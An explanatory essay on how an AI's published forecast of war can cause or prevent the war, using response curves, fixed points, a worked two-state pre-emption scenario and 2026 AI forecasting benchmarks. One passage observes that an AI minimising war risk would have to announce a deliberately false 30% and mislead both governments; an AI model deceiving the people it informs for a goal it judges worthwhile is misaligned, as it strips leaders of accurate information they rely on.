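# When an AI's forecast of war is known to those who decide: how it can cause the war or prevent it

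## How a forecast can change the event it predicts

A forecast of war can affect whether war breaks out if it reaches the leaders who make that decision, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. A government that learns of a 70% chance of attack by its neighbour may call up reserves, strike first, ask an ally for help or send an envoy with an offer. Each of these steps changes the chance of war, so the forecast has already altered the situation it described by the time anyone can check the 70%.

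A forecast that becomes known can make the predicted event more or less likely than if the forecast had stayed secret. It is called a *self-fulfilling forecast* if it makes the event more likely and a *self-negating forecast* if it makes the event less likely. Economists and sociologists studied both during the twentieth century, mostly in relation to prices, banks and elections. Machine-learning researchers now use the term *performative prediction* for any prediction that influences the outcome it predicts.

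### Bank runs and traffic jams

The American sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" and explained it with a fictional bank in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The Last National Bank is sound and could easily turn much of what it owns into cash. A false rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. No bank can repay everyone at once, so when worried depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue worries others, and within two days the bank fails. Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, because predictions of the comet's return do not affect its orbit.

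In one of Merton's examples, two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stocks of weapons grow, and eventually "the anticipation of war helps create the actuality".

Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at the start and becomes true because people act on it. This definition fits a rumour about a bank better than it fits a probability, since a 30% chance of war is neither true nor false when someone announces it. Comparing the risk of war if the forecast is disclosed with the risk if it is kept secret avoids this problem. The comparison also covers cases that Merton's definition leaves out, where war was already likely and the forecast made it more likely.

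Merton mentioned the opposite case, in which a prediction prevents the event it predicts, only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". For example, a radio station predicts a jam on the coast road for Saturday morning, enough drivers leave early or go inland, and the coast road stays clear. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) attributes the difference between the traffic jam and the bank run to two types of people. "Hermits", such as drivers who avoid a crowded road, do the opposite of what they expect others to do, while "trackers", such as depositors who join a run, do the same as they expect others to do.

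In a crisis between states, one state may behave like a tracker, attacking only because it expects an attack, while another behaves like a hermit, backing down because it expects its rival to stand firm. So even if we know that a forecast will reach both governments, we can't tell from that alone whether it will make war more or less likely.

### The response curve and its fixed points

The *baseline risk*, b, is the probability of war if nobody who can act on the forecast learns of it. The *response curve*, f(p), gives the actual probability of war once a forecaster has announced the probability p. A forecast is self-fulfilling when f(p) is greater than b and self-negating when it is less than b. A *fixed point* is an announced probability that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so f(p) = p.

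The baseline risk need not be a fixed point. Suppose b is 20% and the forecaster publishes that number. Leaders who had feared a 50% risk may stand their forces down, while leaders who had thought the risk negligible may mobilise. Either reaction moves the probability away from 20%, so publication makes a previously accurate forecast wrong.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a worked curve for a modern version of Merton's bank. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run, and readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response curve is

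f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of those three announcements is correct once readers have reacted. Other announcements are inaccurate. If the AI announces 30%, the formula gives a real probability of about 25%, and if it announces 70%, the formula gives about 72%.

These misses are small, but they add up if the newspaper keeps correcting its forecast. After announcing 30% and finding 25%, it announces 25% and finds 20%, and so on down towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, the same process takes it up towards 90%. The fixed point at 60% is also an accurate forecast, but if the newspaper announces a slightly higher or lower number, its corrections move it further away. The same bank, with the same depositors, can therefore have a small risk of a run or a very large one, and the forecast can be accurate in either case.

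### Why a correct announcement usually exists

Because people can react to a public forecast of their behaviour, it is unclear whether any such forecast can be right. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing them could set off reactions that made them wrong. Two papers from 1954 answered this doubt. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) considered a forecast of a price, which changes when suppliers read the forecast and adjust what they bring to market. Herbert Simon treated the equivalent problem for election polls, which can change the votes they are meant to predict.

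Both papers reached the same result using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem from topology. For a single probability, the theorem means that if f is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, at least one announcement stays correct after people react to it.

A graph shows why. The horizontal axis is the announced probability, the vertical axis is the actual probability, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at an announced probability of 0, because the actual probability cannot be below 0, and ends on or below it at an announced probability of 1, because the actual probability cannot exceed 1. If the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal at some point, where f(p) = p.

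This guarantee still allows several fixed points, as the bank example showed. Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is only one if readers dampen the forecast, meaning that an extra percentage point in the announcement always moves the real probability by less than a point. There is also only one if the curve always falls as p rises, however steep it is. Several fixed points are possible where readers amplify the forecast, as frightened depositors or general staffs may.

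Finding a fixed point is a separate problem from proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the announcement. This requirement is hard to meet for war, because the forecaster would need to know how each leadership reads intelligence, whom it trusts, and what it would do if the forecast were 40% that it would not do if it were 30%.

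A jump in the curve can remove the fixed point. For example, a government might send mediators to a border dispute only if the announced risk of war is at least 50%. The risk is 60% without mediators and 10% with them. If the forecaster announces 60%, the mediators go and the risk falls to 10%. If the forecaster announces 10%, nobody goes and the risk is 60%. Any other number would also be wrong, because the risk can only be 10% or 60%.

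How often this happens in practice depends on how sharp the trigger is and whether the forecaster knows where it lies. If the government might act at any threshold between 40% and 60%, all equally likely, then the probability of war, averaged over these thresholds, falls in a straight line from 60% to 10% as the announced probability rises from 40% to 60%. The curve is continuous again, and the announced and actual probabilities are equal at about 46%. Uncertainty about other people's decisions usually makes forecasting harder, but here it makes a correct announcement possible again. Published alert levels and treaty triggers would have the opposite effect because they make the threshold sharp and known.

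Later work both narrowed and extended the 1954 result. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction is based on a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a learning algorithm can efficiently find accurate predictions by randomising them, even when the response curve has jumps. In the mediation example with a sharp trigger at 50%, a forecaster could announce 49% in four crises out of five and 50% in the fifth. War would then follow in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% of the crises. Each forecast is far from the chance of war that follows it, but the average forecast is close to the overall rate of war, so no test that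 treats 49% and 50% as nearly the same number would detect the errors.

The algorithm learns from the outcomes that follow its forecasts. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving the error takes four times as many. Hospitals and schools can supply thousands of cases, far more than two hostile states can. A leader facing one crisis also has little use for forecasts that are right on average over many hypothetical ones.

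### Accuracy and effect are separate questions

Comparing f(p) with p shows whether the announcement was accurate, and comparing f(p) with the baseline risk b shows whether it did harm. People often confuse these questions, as when they assume that a forecast that came true served its readers, or that one that failed was a false alarm. The table makes both comparisons for the mediating government with the uncertain threshold, and for an invented rival state that arms itself, and may strike, when it hears that war is likely.

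| Who reads the forecast | Baseline risk | Announced | Actual risk afterwards | Error of the announcement | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediating government | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30 points | none |
| Mediating government | 60% | 46% | 46% | none | 14 points lower |
| Mediating government | 60% | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 50 points lower |
| Frightened rival, fully convinced | 20% | 70% | 70% | none | 50 points higher |
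| Frightened rival, half convinced | 20% | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 20 points higher |

In the third row, the forecaster publishes the true baseline risk. The mediators go, war becomes unlikely, and the forecast looks badly wrong, even though it is the most useful announcement in the table. The forecast in the fourth row is exactly right, but publishing it more than triples the risk of war.

A forecaster who wants peace can succeed by announcing whatever number frightens mediators most only while the mediators believe the numbers. Once they notice that high forecasts tend to precede quiet months, they stop travelling, and the response curve changes shape.

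A good track record cannot show whether a forecast does harm either. Merton saw that after a self-fulfilling prophecy "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof". Perdomo shows statistically that a forecaster who influences outcomes and still matches them produces the same data as one who has no influence and is merely very good. Perdomo also shows that such a forecaster can pass every test of calibration, which checks whether announced probabilities match observed frequencies, while explaining none of the variation in what happens. For example, a forecaster who always announces 50%, and thereby causes war half of the time, is perfectly calibrated.

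To detect harm one needs the baseline risk, and nobody observes that once the forecast is out.

### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

A forecast influences leaders only if they take it seriously, and by late 2026 they have reason to do so with AI forecasts. These are usually compared with the forecasts of superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems assign probabilities to future events. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms, and the rest are generated by applying templates to data series, including a database of armed conflict.

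In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time (one-sided p = 0.41). On questions from prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

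In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) puts the scores on a scale that is easier to read, where answering 50% to everything scores 50 and always being certain and right scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8, both well above guessing but far from perfect. Ordinary people score 62.8, and general-purpose language models without special tuning score a little over 61.

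Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a stake in the comparison, objected within weeks. Its *Not So Fast* pointed out that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. Teams normally do better than individuals. The institute concedes that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

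Good Judgment also suspects that some systems rely on the market prices they can see. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the ForecastBench data, gives this suspicion some support. It found that, after a correction for the number of forecasters tested, none had beaten the market price it was given. But this result also applies to the superforecasters' median, so it is weaker evidence against AI skill in particular than it first seems.

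In contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, professionals make new forecasts in each round on questions that bots also answer, so the complaint about the old human baseline does not apply. In the spring 2026 round, ten professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then compared the professionals' pooled forecast with the pooled forecast of the ten bots that had done best on other questions.

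The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. Zero means a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by about 20 points per question, roughly the score if they had given the true outcome 61% and the other team had given it 50%. By spring 2026 the lead had fallen to 1.25 points.

The newest result, published on 1 December 2026, is closer still. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, about the difference between 50.13% and 50%. The p-value is 0.935, so two equally skilled teams would show a gap at least this large about 94 times in 100. Either side could still have a modest real advantage that the test did not detect. When Wilson ranked people and bots together, individual professionals took the top four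 places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

In August 2026, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, judged AI systems close to the best people on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that language models could not compete with them (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and holds that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. The evidence suggests that the best specialised systems and the best people are roughly equal.

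Speed and cost matter at least as much for a government in a crisis. Alexander says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while de Neufville finds that a language model does a week of a skilled person's research in half an hour. A leader can therefore ask for a new forecast every time the other side moves a division, and can assume the other side is doing the same.

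All of these contests, however, measure skill on events that the forecasts don't affect. Metaculus's spring questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and what petrol would cost in April, and no bot's answer was going to change either figure. For war, the equivalent skill is estimating the baseline risk. A system would also need an accurate response curve to announce a number that will still be right after two frightened governments have read it, and the tournaments offer almost no evidence on whether it could estimate one. The closest skill to that is forecasting what would happen if someone took a given action, which Alexander lists first among the remaining challenges.

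## A worked scenario: two rival states and an AI that forecasts war

Two fictional states, A and B, dispute a river valley on their common border. Each could destroy much of the other's air force on the ground in a surprise attack, but neither government wants war. Both trust the same AI system, which announces a probability p that war between them will begin within 90 days. Each knows that the other has heard the number. If the AI did not announce its estimate, the risk of war would be 20%. All the scenario's numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

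### When striking first looks cheaper than waiting

Suppose each leader puts the cost of peace at 0, the cost of a war that begins with their own surprise attack at 40, and the cost of a war that begins with the rival's at 100. Let q be the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will attack. Waiting has an expected cost of

q × 100 + (1 − q) × 0 = 100q.

The leader loses 40 by attacking, whatever the rival had planned, so attacking is better when 100q is greater than 40, which means when q is above 40%. Strategists call it a *pre-emptive attack* when one side strikes first because the other seems about to strike.

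Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), called this threshold the "critical risk". It equals how much worse striking first is than peace, divided by how much worse being struck first is than peace. Ellsberg pointed out that a government may greatly prefer peace to any war and still attack, if it is sure enough that the other side will attack.

The threshold depends on the weapons each side has and where it keeps them. If A moves its aircraft into hardened shelters, so that it loses 50 instead of 100 if struck first, its threshold doubles to 80%. Ellsberg favoured missile submarines and mobile missiles because they survive an attack without adding much to their owner's ability to launch one. Unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe would be dangerous to the Soviet Union if fired first, but easy for it to destroy if it attacked first. If B puts such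 missiles near the border, A might lose 160 if struck first, and B might lose only 25 by striking first. Both thresholds would then fall to 25%.

In some wars the threshold is above 100%, so even a forecast of certain war is no reason to attack. This happens when a state expects to lose more by attacking than by waiting behind good defences. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis contrasted the armies and navies of 1914. The armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation, so they were under strong pressure to attack first once war seemed likely. The navies knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts favoured the defender, and they prepared to defend. Trenches and machine guns soon proved the armies wrong, but leaders act on the losses they expect, and in 1914 they expected to win quickly with few losses.

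A threshold of 40% may seem shockingly low. A leader who attacks at exactly 40% starts a war that, in six cases out of ten, the rival would not have started. The political scientist Idean Salehyan asks whether an 80% chance of a North Korean attack within a year would justify striking first, or whether it would take 95% or 99%, and finds no clear ethical standard. The scenario does not supply one either, and its leaders count only their own side's costs, not the enemy's dead.

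### Why each leader reads the whole forecast as the rival's intent

The AI's number covers a war begun by either side. Let a be the chance that A attacks and b the chance that B does, and treat the two as independent. Then

p = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b).

Suppose the AI's announced forecast is 45%, with both states equally likely to attack. Solving the equation gives about 26% for each. That is well below 40%, so neither leader has a reason to strike.

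But A's leader knows that A has no plan to attack, so she sets a to zero and concludes from the equation that the probability of B attacking, b, is 45%. B's leader, who knows that B has no such plan, likewise concludes that A will attack with a probability of 45%. Both estimates are now above the threshold, because the leaders have counted the same risk twice by each attributing all of it to the other state.

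Their mistake is easy to make. The AI has no access to A's cabinet meetings, so part of its 45% reflects doubt about A. A's leader should remove that part and keep the 26% that concerns B. To do so, the leader would have to know how the AI divided the risk, which a single number doesn't show, and accept that a well-informed outsider could suspect A of planning an attack. If both leaders made the correction, neither would think a first strike worthwhile until the announced forecast reached 64%, the value of p at which a and b are both 40%.

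The historian Herbert Butterfield argued in 1951 that people could not see how their own peaceful intentions might look threatening to others, as Booth and Wheeler recount in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008). Jervis found an example in the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. By this reasoning, any Soviet alarm at the treaty would be evidence of guilt.

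In much simpler settings, too, people fear attacks that nobody wants to make. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, had pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all their earnings, could expect much less in later rounds and could no longer strike back. They found no pure nastiness among the players but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust considerably reduced the hostility. A game for money can't show how a cabinet would behave.

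### Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Once each leader suspects the other, each can also suspect that the other suspects them. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Schelling asked whether these layers of suspicion could lead to an attack even when the temptation to strike first was too small to cause one by itself.

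For two calculating players who know the odds, the answer was no. In Schelling's model, each side has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through madness, error or a hidden preference for war. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking wrongly, choosing to wait is worth 0.64 and choosing to attack 0.4, so both wait. If one side's chance is 80%, the other does better by attacking, and the first side can work this out, so it attacks too.

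The switch comes at 50%. Below it, the players' fear of each other's fear adds nothing to the original risks, and above it war is certain. Applied to A and B, this result would put a sudden step in the response curve, with forecasts below the threshold provoking no attack and forecasts above it making one certain.

Schelling then identified conditions under which fear does build up gradually. One is nervousness, which makes a frightened person more likely to shoot without having decided to. Another is a divided government, whose members have different thresholds, so that a vote for war becomes more likely as the danger seems to grow. The most important for modern states is an imperfect warning system, which can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. For a given budget, its operators can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A government that fears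 attack will require less evidence before it "retaliates", which makes it more likely to attack by mistake and gives its rival good reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

How far this process goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose something raises A's chance of attacking by 10 points, and each side adds half a point to its own chance for every point it sees the other's chance rise. The process settles with A's chance up by 13.3 points. If each side adds nine-tenths of a point, A's chance rises by about 53 points. If each adds a full point or more, the process never settles.

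Because of the warning system, even a forecast far below 40% can be dangerous. Suppose A's radar picks up a pattern that is six times as likely during a real attack as on an ordinary night. If A's commanders had put the chance of an attack that night at 5%, the signal raises it to 24%, and they wait. If an alarming forecast had already led them to put it at 12%, the same signal raises it to 45%, and they have a reason to strike even if the alarm is false.

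History gives some reason to doubt that states react so sharply. An essay published by the Carnegie Council cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who counted only three pre-emptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. The essay attributes their rarity to uncertainty, since rivals seldom know whether the other side is preparing to attack or to defend itself. This suggests that the response curve was fairly flat in most past crises. But a forecast that both sides trust would remove some of that uncertainty, so the historical record may understate the danger.

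### Precautions that prevent war, and precautions that look like preparations for it

A forecast of 30% is below the threshold for attacking but still gives a leader a strong reason to act. At that risk, waiting has an expected loss of 30. A diplomatic mission that cuts the chance of an attack from 30% to 20% lowers the expected loss by 10, so it is well worth sending if the mission itself involves a loss of only 2. The leaders of A and B can ask a third state to mediate over the valley, promise each other not to strike first, or make their own forces harder to destroy.

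A promise works best when it gives the other side a reason to believe it. Jervis cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles, he also told President Kennedy that the Soviet Union could not successfully attack the United States. If that was true, the Americans did not need to pre-empt a Soviet attack.

Israel and Iran exchanged promises of this kind in December 2025, about two months before they went to war. Israeli officials had warned Washington that an Iranian missile exercise might be cover for an attack. *Israel tells U.S. Iran missile drill could be cover for an attack* (Axios, 2025) quotes an Israeli source who put the chance of an attack at "less than 50%" but said nobody would take the risk of calling it only an exercise. US intelligence saw no sign of an imminent attack. The article's sources thought the greatest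 danger was that each side would expect the other to attack and try to strike first.

Later that month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *With tensions high, Israel and Iran secretly reassured each other via Russia* (2026), Israel told Iran through Russia that it would not strike unless Iran struck first. Iran replied that it would not attack pre-emptively either. An Israeli broadcaster reported that Israel sent the messages because it feared Iran would act on a mistaken belief that an attack was coming, according to Qasim's *Managing Tension with Iran, Israel Seeks to Avoid Miscalculation*. The Inquirer's sources said Israel also wanted to keep Iran out of a campaign it was preparing against Hezbollah in Lebanon.

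Iran's leaders remained wary. Even if the Israeli promise was sincere, it did not bind the United States, which might attack Iran while Israel dealt with Hezbollah. Israel had also launched a surprise attack in June 2025, while Iran was negotiating with the United States, so a promise alone could not easily reassure them.

Physical measures can be more convincing. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for them, because they can do business only when both have one. In the same way, a rich state might pay to improve its rival's warning system, so that the rival is less likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber. It might even gain by visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise.

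Military alerts are the hardest precaution to judge from outside. Suppose A hears the forecast, calls up its reserves, fuels its aircraft and moves air-defence batteries to the border. B's satellites show the same movements that would precede an attack. Booth and Wheeler call this the "ambiguous symbolism" of weapons and observe that even a shield can be part of an attack when its owner also carries a sword. A's air defences would protect its cities against an unprovoked attack by B, but also against B's retaliation if A struck first. Similarly, Salehyan writes that if South Korea, Japan and the United States put warships on alert because of a forecast, North Korea and China would probably see a provocation and take countermeasures.

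A may also fail to notice that it has alarmed B. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about a rival's actions from uncertainty about how the rival has interpreted one's own actions. In one example, Athens builds up its navy to preserve the existing balance and assumes that Sparta understands this, but Sparta sees aggression. A's leader knows that the alert is a response to the forecast and may assume that B's leader, who has heard the same forecast, understands this too.

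The same alert can therefore make one state less likely to strike first and the other more likely. Suppose A's alert reduces the loss A would suffer if struck first from 100 to 70. A's threshold for pre-empting rises from 40% to 57%, so A is less likely to pre-empt. But if the alert also raises B's estimate of the chance that A will attack from 30% to 45%, that estimate is now above B's own threshold for pre-empting. Opening bomb shelters or calling in mediators carries much less of this risk than fuelling aircraft.

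### The two effects in one response curve

In this scenario the response curve f(p) consists of three straight lines, which join the points (0, 0.20), (0.30, 0.08), (0.70, 0.88) and (1, 0.88):

- f(p) = 0.20 − 0.4p, for p from 0 to 0.30
- f(p) = 2p − 0.52, for p from 0.30 to 0.70
- f(p) = 0.88, for p above 0.70

On the first line, precautions have the larger effect. If the AI announces 0%, the leaders do nothing new and the risk stays at its baseline of 20%. Each additional 10 points in the announcement prompts enough mediation and reassurance to lower the actual risk by 4 points, until it reaches its minimum of 8% when the AI announces 30%.

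The second line reflects the temptation to pre-empt. One attacker is enough to start a war, so the risk depends on the lower of the two leaders' estimates of what they would lose by striking first. The earlier calculation put this estimate at 40, but the AI can't determine it exactly. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 70, and that both leaders take the whole forecast as the chance that their rival intends to attack. An announcement of 30% then pushes neither leader over the threshold, one of 50% pushes at least one over in half of all cases, and one of 70% does so in every case. Crossing the threshold raises the risk of war from 8% to 88%. The risk doesn't reach 100% because an ally may restrain the leader, or the 90 days may run out first. Between announcements of 30% and 70%, each extra point announced adds two points to the actual risk.

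Each of the three lines has one fixed point, where f(p) = p:

- 0.20 − 0.4p = p gives p = 0.20/1.4, or about 0.143
- 2p − 0.52 = p gives p = 0.52
- the flat line gives p = 0.88

The AI could therefore announce 14.3%, 52% or 88% and be exactly right each time, about the same two states in the same dispute.

The fixed point at 52% is unstable, like the one at 60% in the bank example. The table shows what happens from two starting points if the AI keeps correcting its forecast, as the newspaper did.

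| Announcement | Starting at 45% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 60% |
| Second | 38% | 68% |
| Third | 24% | 84% |
| Fourth | 10.4% | 88% |
| Fifth | 15.8% | 88% |
| Sixth | 13.7% | 88% |

Announcements that start at 45% fall, overshoot slightly and converge on 14.3%. Those that start at 60% climb to 88% and stay there. Near the fixed point at 52%, each update doubles the announcement's distance from it. An AI that starts at 51% goes on to announce 50%, 48%, 44%, 36% and then 20%, while one that starts at 53% goes on to announce 54%, 56%, 60%, 68%, 84% and then 88%. This two-point difference determines whether the two states end up with a low risk of war or a very high one, and it is far too small for any forecaster to detect reliably in a single crisis.

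### What different announcements do to the risk

The next table gives the result of a single announcement, with no later updates. The baseline risk is 20% in every row.

| Announced | Actual risk afterwards | Change from baseline | Error of the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | 14.3% | 5.7 points lower | none |
| 20% | 12% | 8 points lower | 8 points too high |
| 30% | 8% | 12 points lower | 22 points too high |
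| 36% | 20% | none | 16 points too high |
| 45% | 38% | 18 points higher | 7 points too high |
| 52% | 52% | 32 points higher | none |
| 88% | 88% | 68 points higher | none |

If the AI publishes its secret estimate of 20%, the leaders take precautions and the risk falls to 12%. The published number is now wrong, but the outcome is good for A and B because the risk of war has dropped by two-fifths.

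If the AI announces a 45% risk of war, the actual risk nearly doubles, from 20% to 38%. The forecast is self-fulfilling, but it still looks too pessimistic because 38% is below the announced 45%. A reviewer who checked only its accuracy might ask the developers to correct a tendency to exaggerate, without suspecting that the forecast had helped to cause a war.

The announcement that protects A and B best is 30%, which brings the risk down to 8%. But 30% is false on any reading: the risk was 20% before the announcement and is 8% after it. An AI that tried to minimise the risk of war would have to mislead both governments. (Whether any scoring system would reward it for doing so is a separate question.)

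This well-meant exaggeration also leaves little room for error. Announcements up to 36% reduce the risk or leave it unchanged, and anything higher increases it. Suppose the leaders are more nervous than the AI estimates, so that the true curve lies 10 points further to the left. Announcing 30% then has the effect that 40% has on the original curve. The risk rises to 28%, so the false forecast would make war more likely. Publishing 20% would be safer, because it gives a risk of 8% on the shifted curve.

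### Which assumptions matter most

The forecast's effect on the risk of war depends largely on whether the leaders trust the AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they act on the forecast, and that otherwise they ignore it. The actual risk is then halfway between f(p) and 20%. Announcing 88% produces a risk of 54%, so that forecast is no longer accurate. The fixed points at 52% and 88% both disappear, leaving only one, at about 16.7%. The high fixed points exist only if the chance that the leaders act on the forecast is at least about 74%.

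Distrust also reduces the protection a forecast can give. If leaders are as likely to disbelieve the AI as to believe it, announcing 30% lowers the risk of war to 14%, instead of the 8% it would reach if they were certain to believe it. It would be worse if leaders ignored any forecast below 40% but believed higher ones, because forecasts could still frighten them into war but could no longer prompt the precautions that would prevent it.

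The double counting matters just as much. If both leaders divide the risk correctly between the two states and everything else stays the same, they are tempted to strike once the announced risk reaches 51%, instead of 30%. An announcement of 45%, which raised the risk to 38% before, now leaves it at 8%. The curve also stays below the diagonal at every announcement above 14.3%, so no high forecast can prove exactly right. The double counting is therefore enough to create the fixed point at 88%. Without it, however, the gap between the curve and the diagonal is only 3 points at its smallest, and an announcement of 90% would still be very dangerous.

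The losses expected from war determine where the rising line sits. The line moves right if both states harden their airfields, because striking first then gains them less, and left if a new weapon rewards surprise. The model also assumes that leaders respond only to the latest number. This is probably too optimistic when the forecast is falling, because a government that mobilised at 45% may not send its reserves home when the announced forecast drops to 38%. The fall towards 14.3% could then stall, while the climb towards 88% would be unaffected.

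The baseline risk and the slope of the curve, the two numbers A and B would most like to know, are invented here. In a real crisis, both would be guesses. Reiter's count of three pre-emptive wars suggests that a slope of 2 is steeper than most rivals have shown. The scenario shows that a forecast can prevent or cause a war depending on the number announced, but evidence from real crises is needed to tell how often states come near the rising line.

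### What an observer sees after 90 quiet days

Suppose the AI announces 30% and 90 days pass without war. Critics call the forecast a false alarm, and its defenders say it prompted the mediation that kept the peace. Salehyan also notes that after any action taken to forestall a conflict, it is hard to tell whether the action worked or the danger was never there.

The absence of war is only weak evidence that the forecast reduced the risk. Peace had a probability of 92% if the forecast cut the risk of war from 20% to 8%, and 80% if the forecast had no effect. Peace is therefore only 1.15 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. An observer who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 53%.

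Peace is also the most likely result after the harmful announcement of 45%, with a 62% chance that no war starts within the 90 days. If none does, both governments might thank the AI for the warning, even though the announcement nearly doubled the risk.

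## Private, shared and public forecasts, and what they say

A and B both heard the same forecast, and each knew that the other had heard it. Real forecasts often reach only one government, or reach the other through a spy. This matters because a rival can see what a government does in response to a forecast, but has to guess why.

### Four ways to disclose a forecast of 45%

Suppose A's leader hears a forecast of a 45% chance of war. She takes all 45% as the chance that B will attack. That is above her threshold of 40%, so she puts her forces on alert while she decides what to do. B's satellites photograph the alerted forces within hours.

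B's leader must now judge how likely A would be to go on alert without planning an attack. Call this the chance of an innocent alert, i. Suppose i is 10% if nothing unusual seems to have happened and 80% if A has just received an alarming forecast, and that A would certainly go on alert before attacking. If B's leader previously put the chance of an attack by A at q, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

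q / (q + (1 − q) × i).

If only A hears the forecast, B's leader starts from A's share of the 20% baseline risk, about 11%. A's alert seems to have no innocent cause, so her estimate jumps to 54%. That is above her threshold for striking first, although she has never heard a forecast. A could avoid this by sending an envoy and leaving its aircraft where they are, which would probably lower the risk of war. But A's leader has her best chance of a surprise attack while B suspects nothing, so a secret forecast helps only if she is patient.

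It is more dangerous to brief both governments separately and let each think that it alone has the forecast. B's leader then starts from 45%, still sees no innocent reason for A's alert, and ends at 89%. A's leader draws the same conclusion from B's alert. Each knows why her own forces are on alert but does not know that the other has the same reason.

If an official in A leaks the forecast to B, B's leader can see why A might be nervous. But she also learns that A kept the forecast secret, as a government planning an attack certainly would. If a peaceful government would keep it secret half the time, i falls from 80% to 40%, and her estimate after the alert is 67%. B's response looks unprovoked to A's leader, who doesn't know about the leak.

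If the AI publishes the forecast, B's leader starts from 45% and expects A to go on alert whether or not it plans to attack. The alert raises her estimate only to 51%.

| Who learns the forecast | B's estimate before the alert | B's estimate after the alert | After the alert, if B divides the risk correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 11% | 54% | 54% |
| Both, separately | 45% | 89% | 78% |
| A, then B through a leak | 45% | 67% | 47% |
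| Everyone | 45% | 51% | 30% |

In the last column, B's leader avoids double counting by attributing only 26 points of the 45% to A. Of the four methods, only publication then keeps her estimate below 40% after an alert. As the response curve showed, publishing 45% lowers the risk of war if both leaders avoid double counting and raises it if neither does.

When a known forecast makes an innocent alert more likely, publishing the forecast alarms B less than a leak or separate briefings would. How publication compares with telling A alone depends on the forecast probability. If B's leader double-counts, any published forecast above about 49% leaves her more afraid than an unexplained alert would.

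### What common knowledge adds

A forecast is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Separate briefings and publication give the two leaders the same number and differ only in whether each leader knows what the other has heard. Because of that difference alone, B's estimate after the alert is 89% in one case and 51% in the other.

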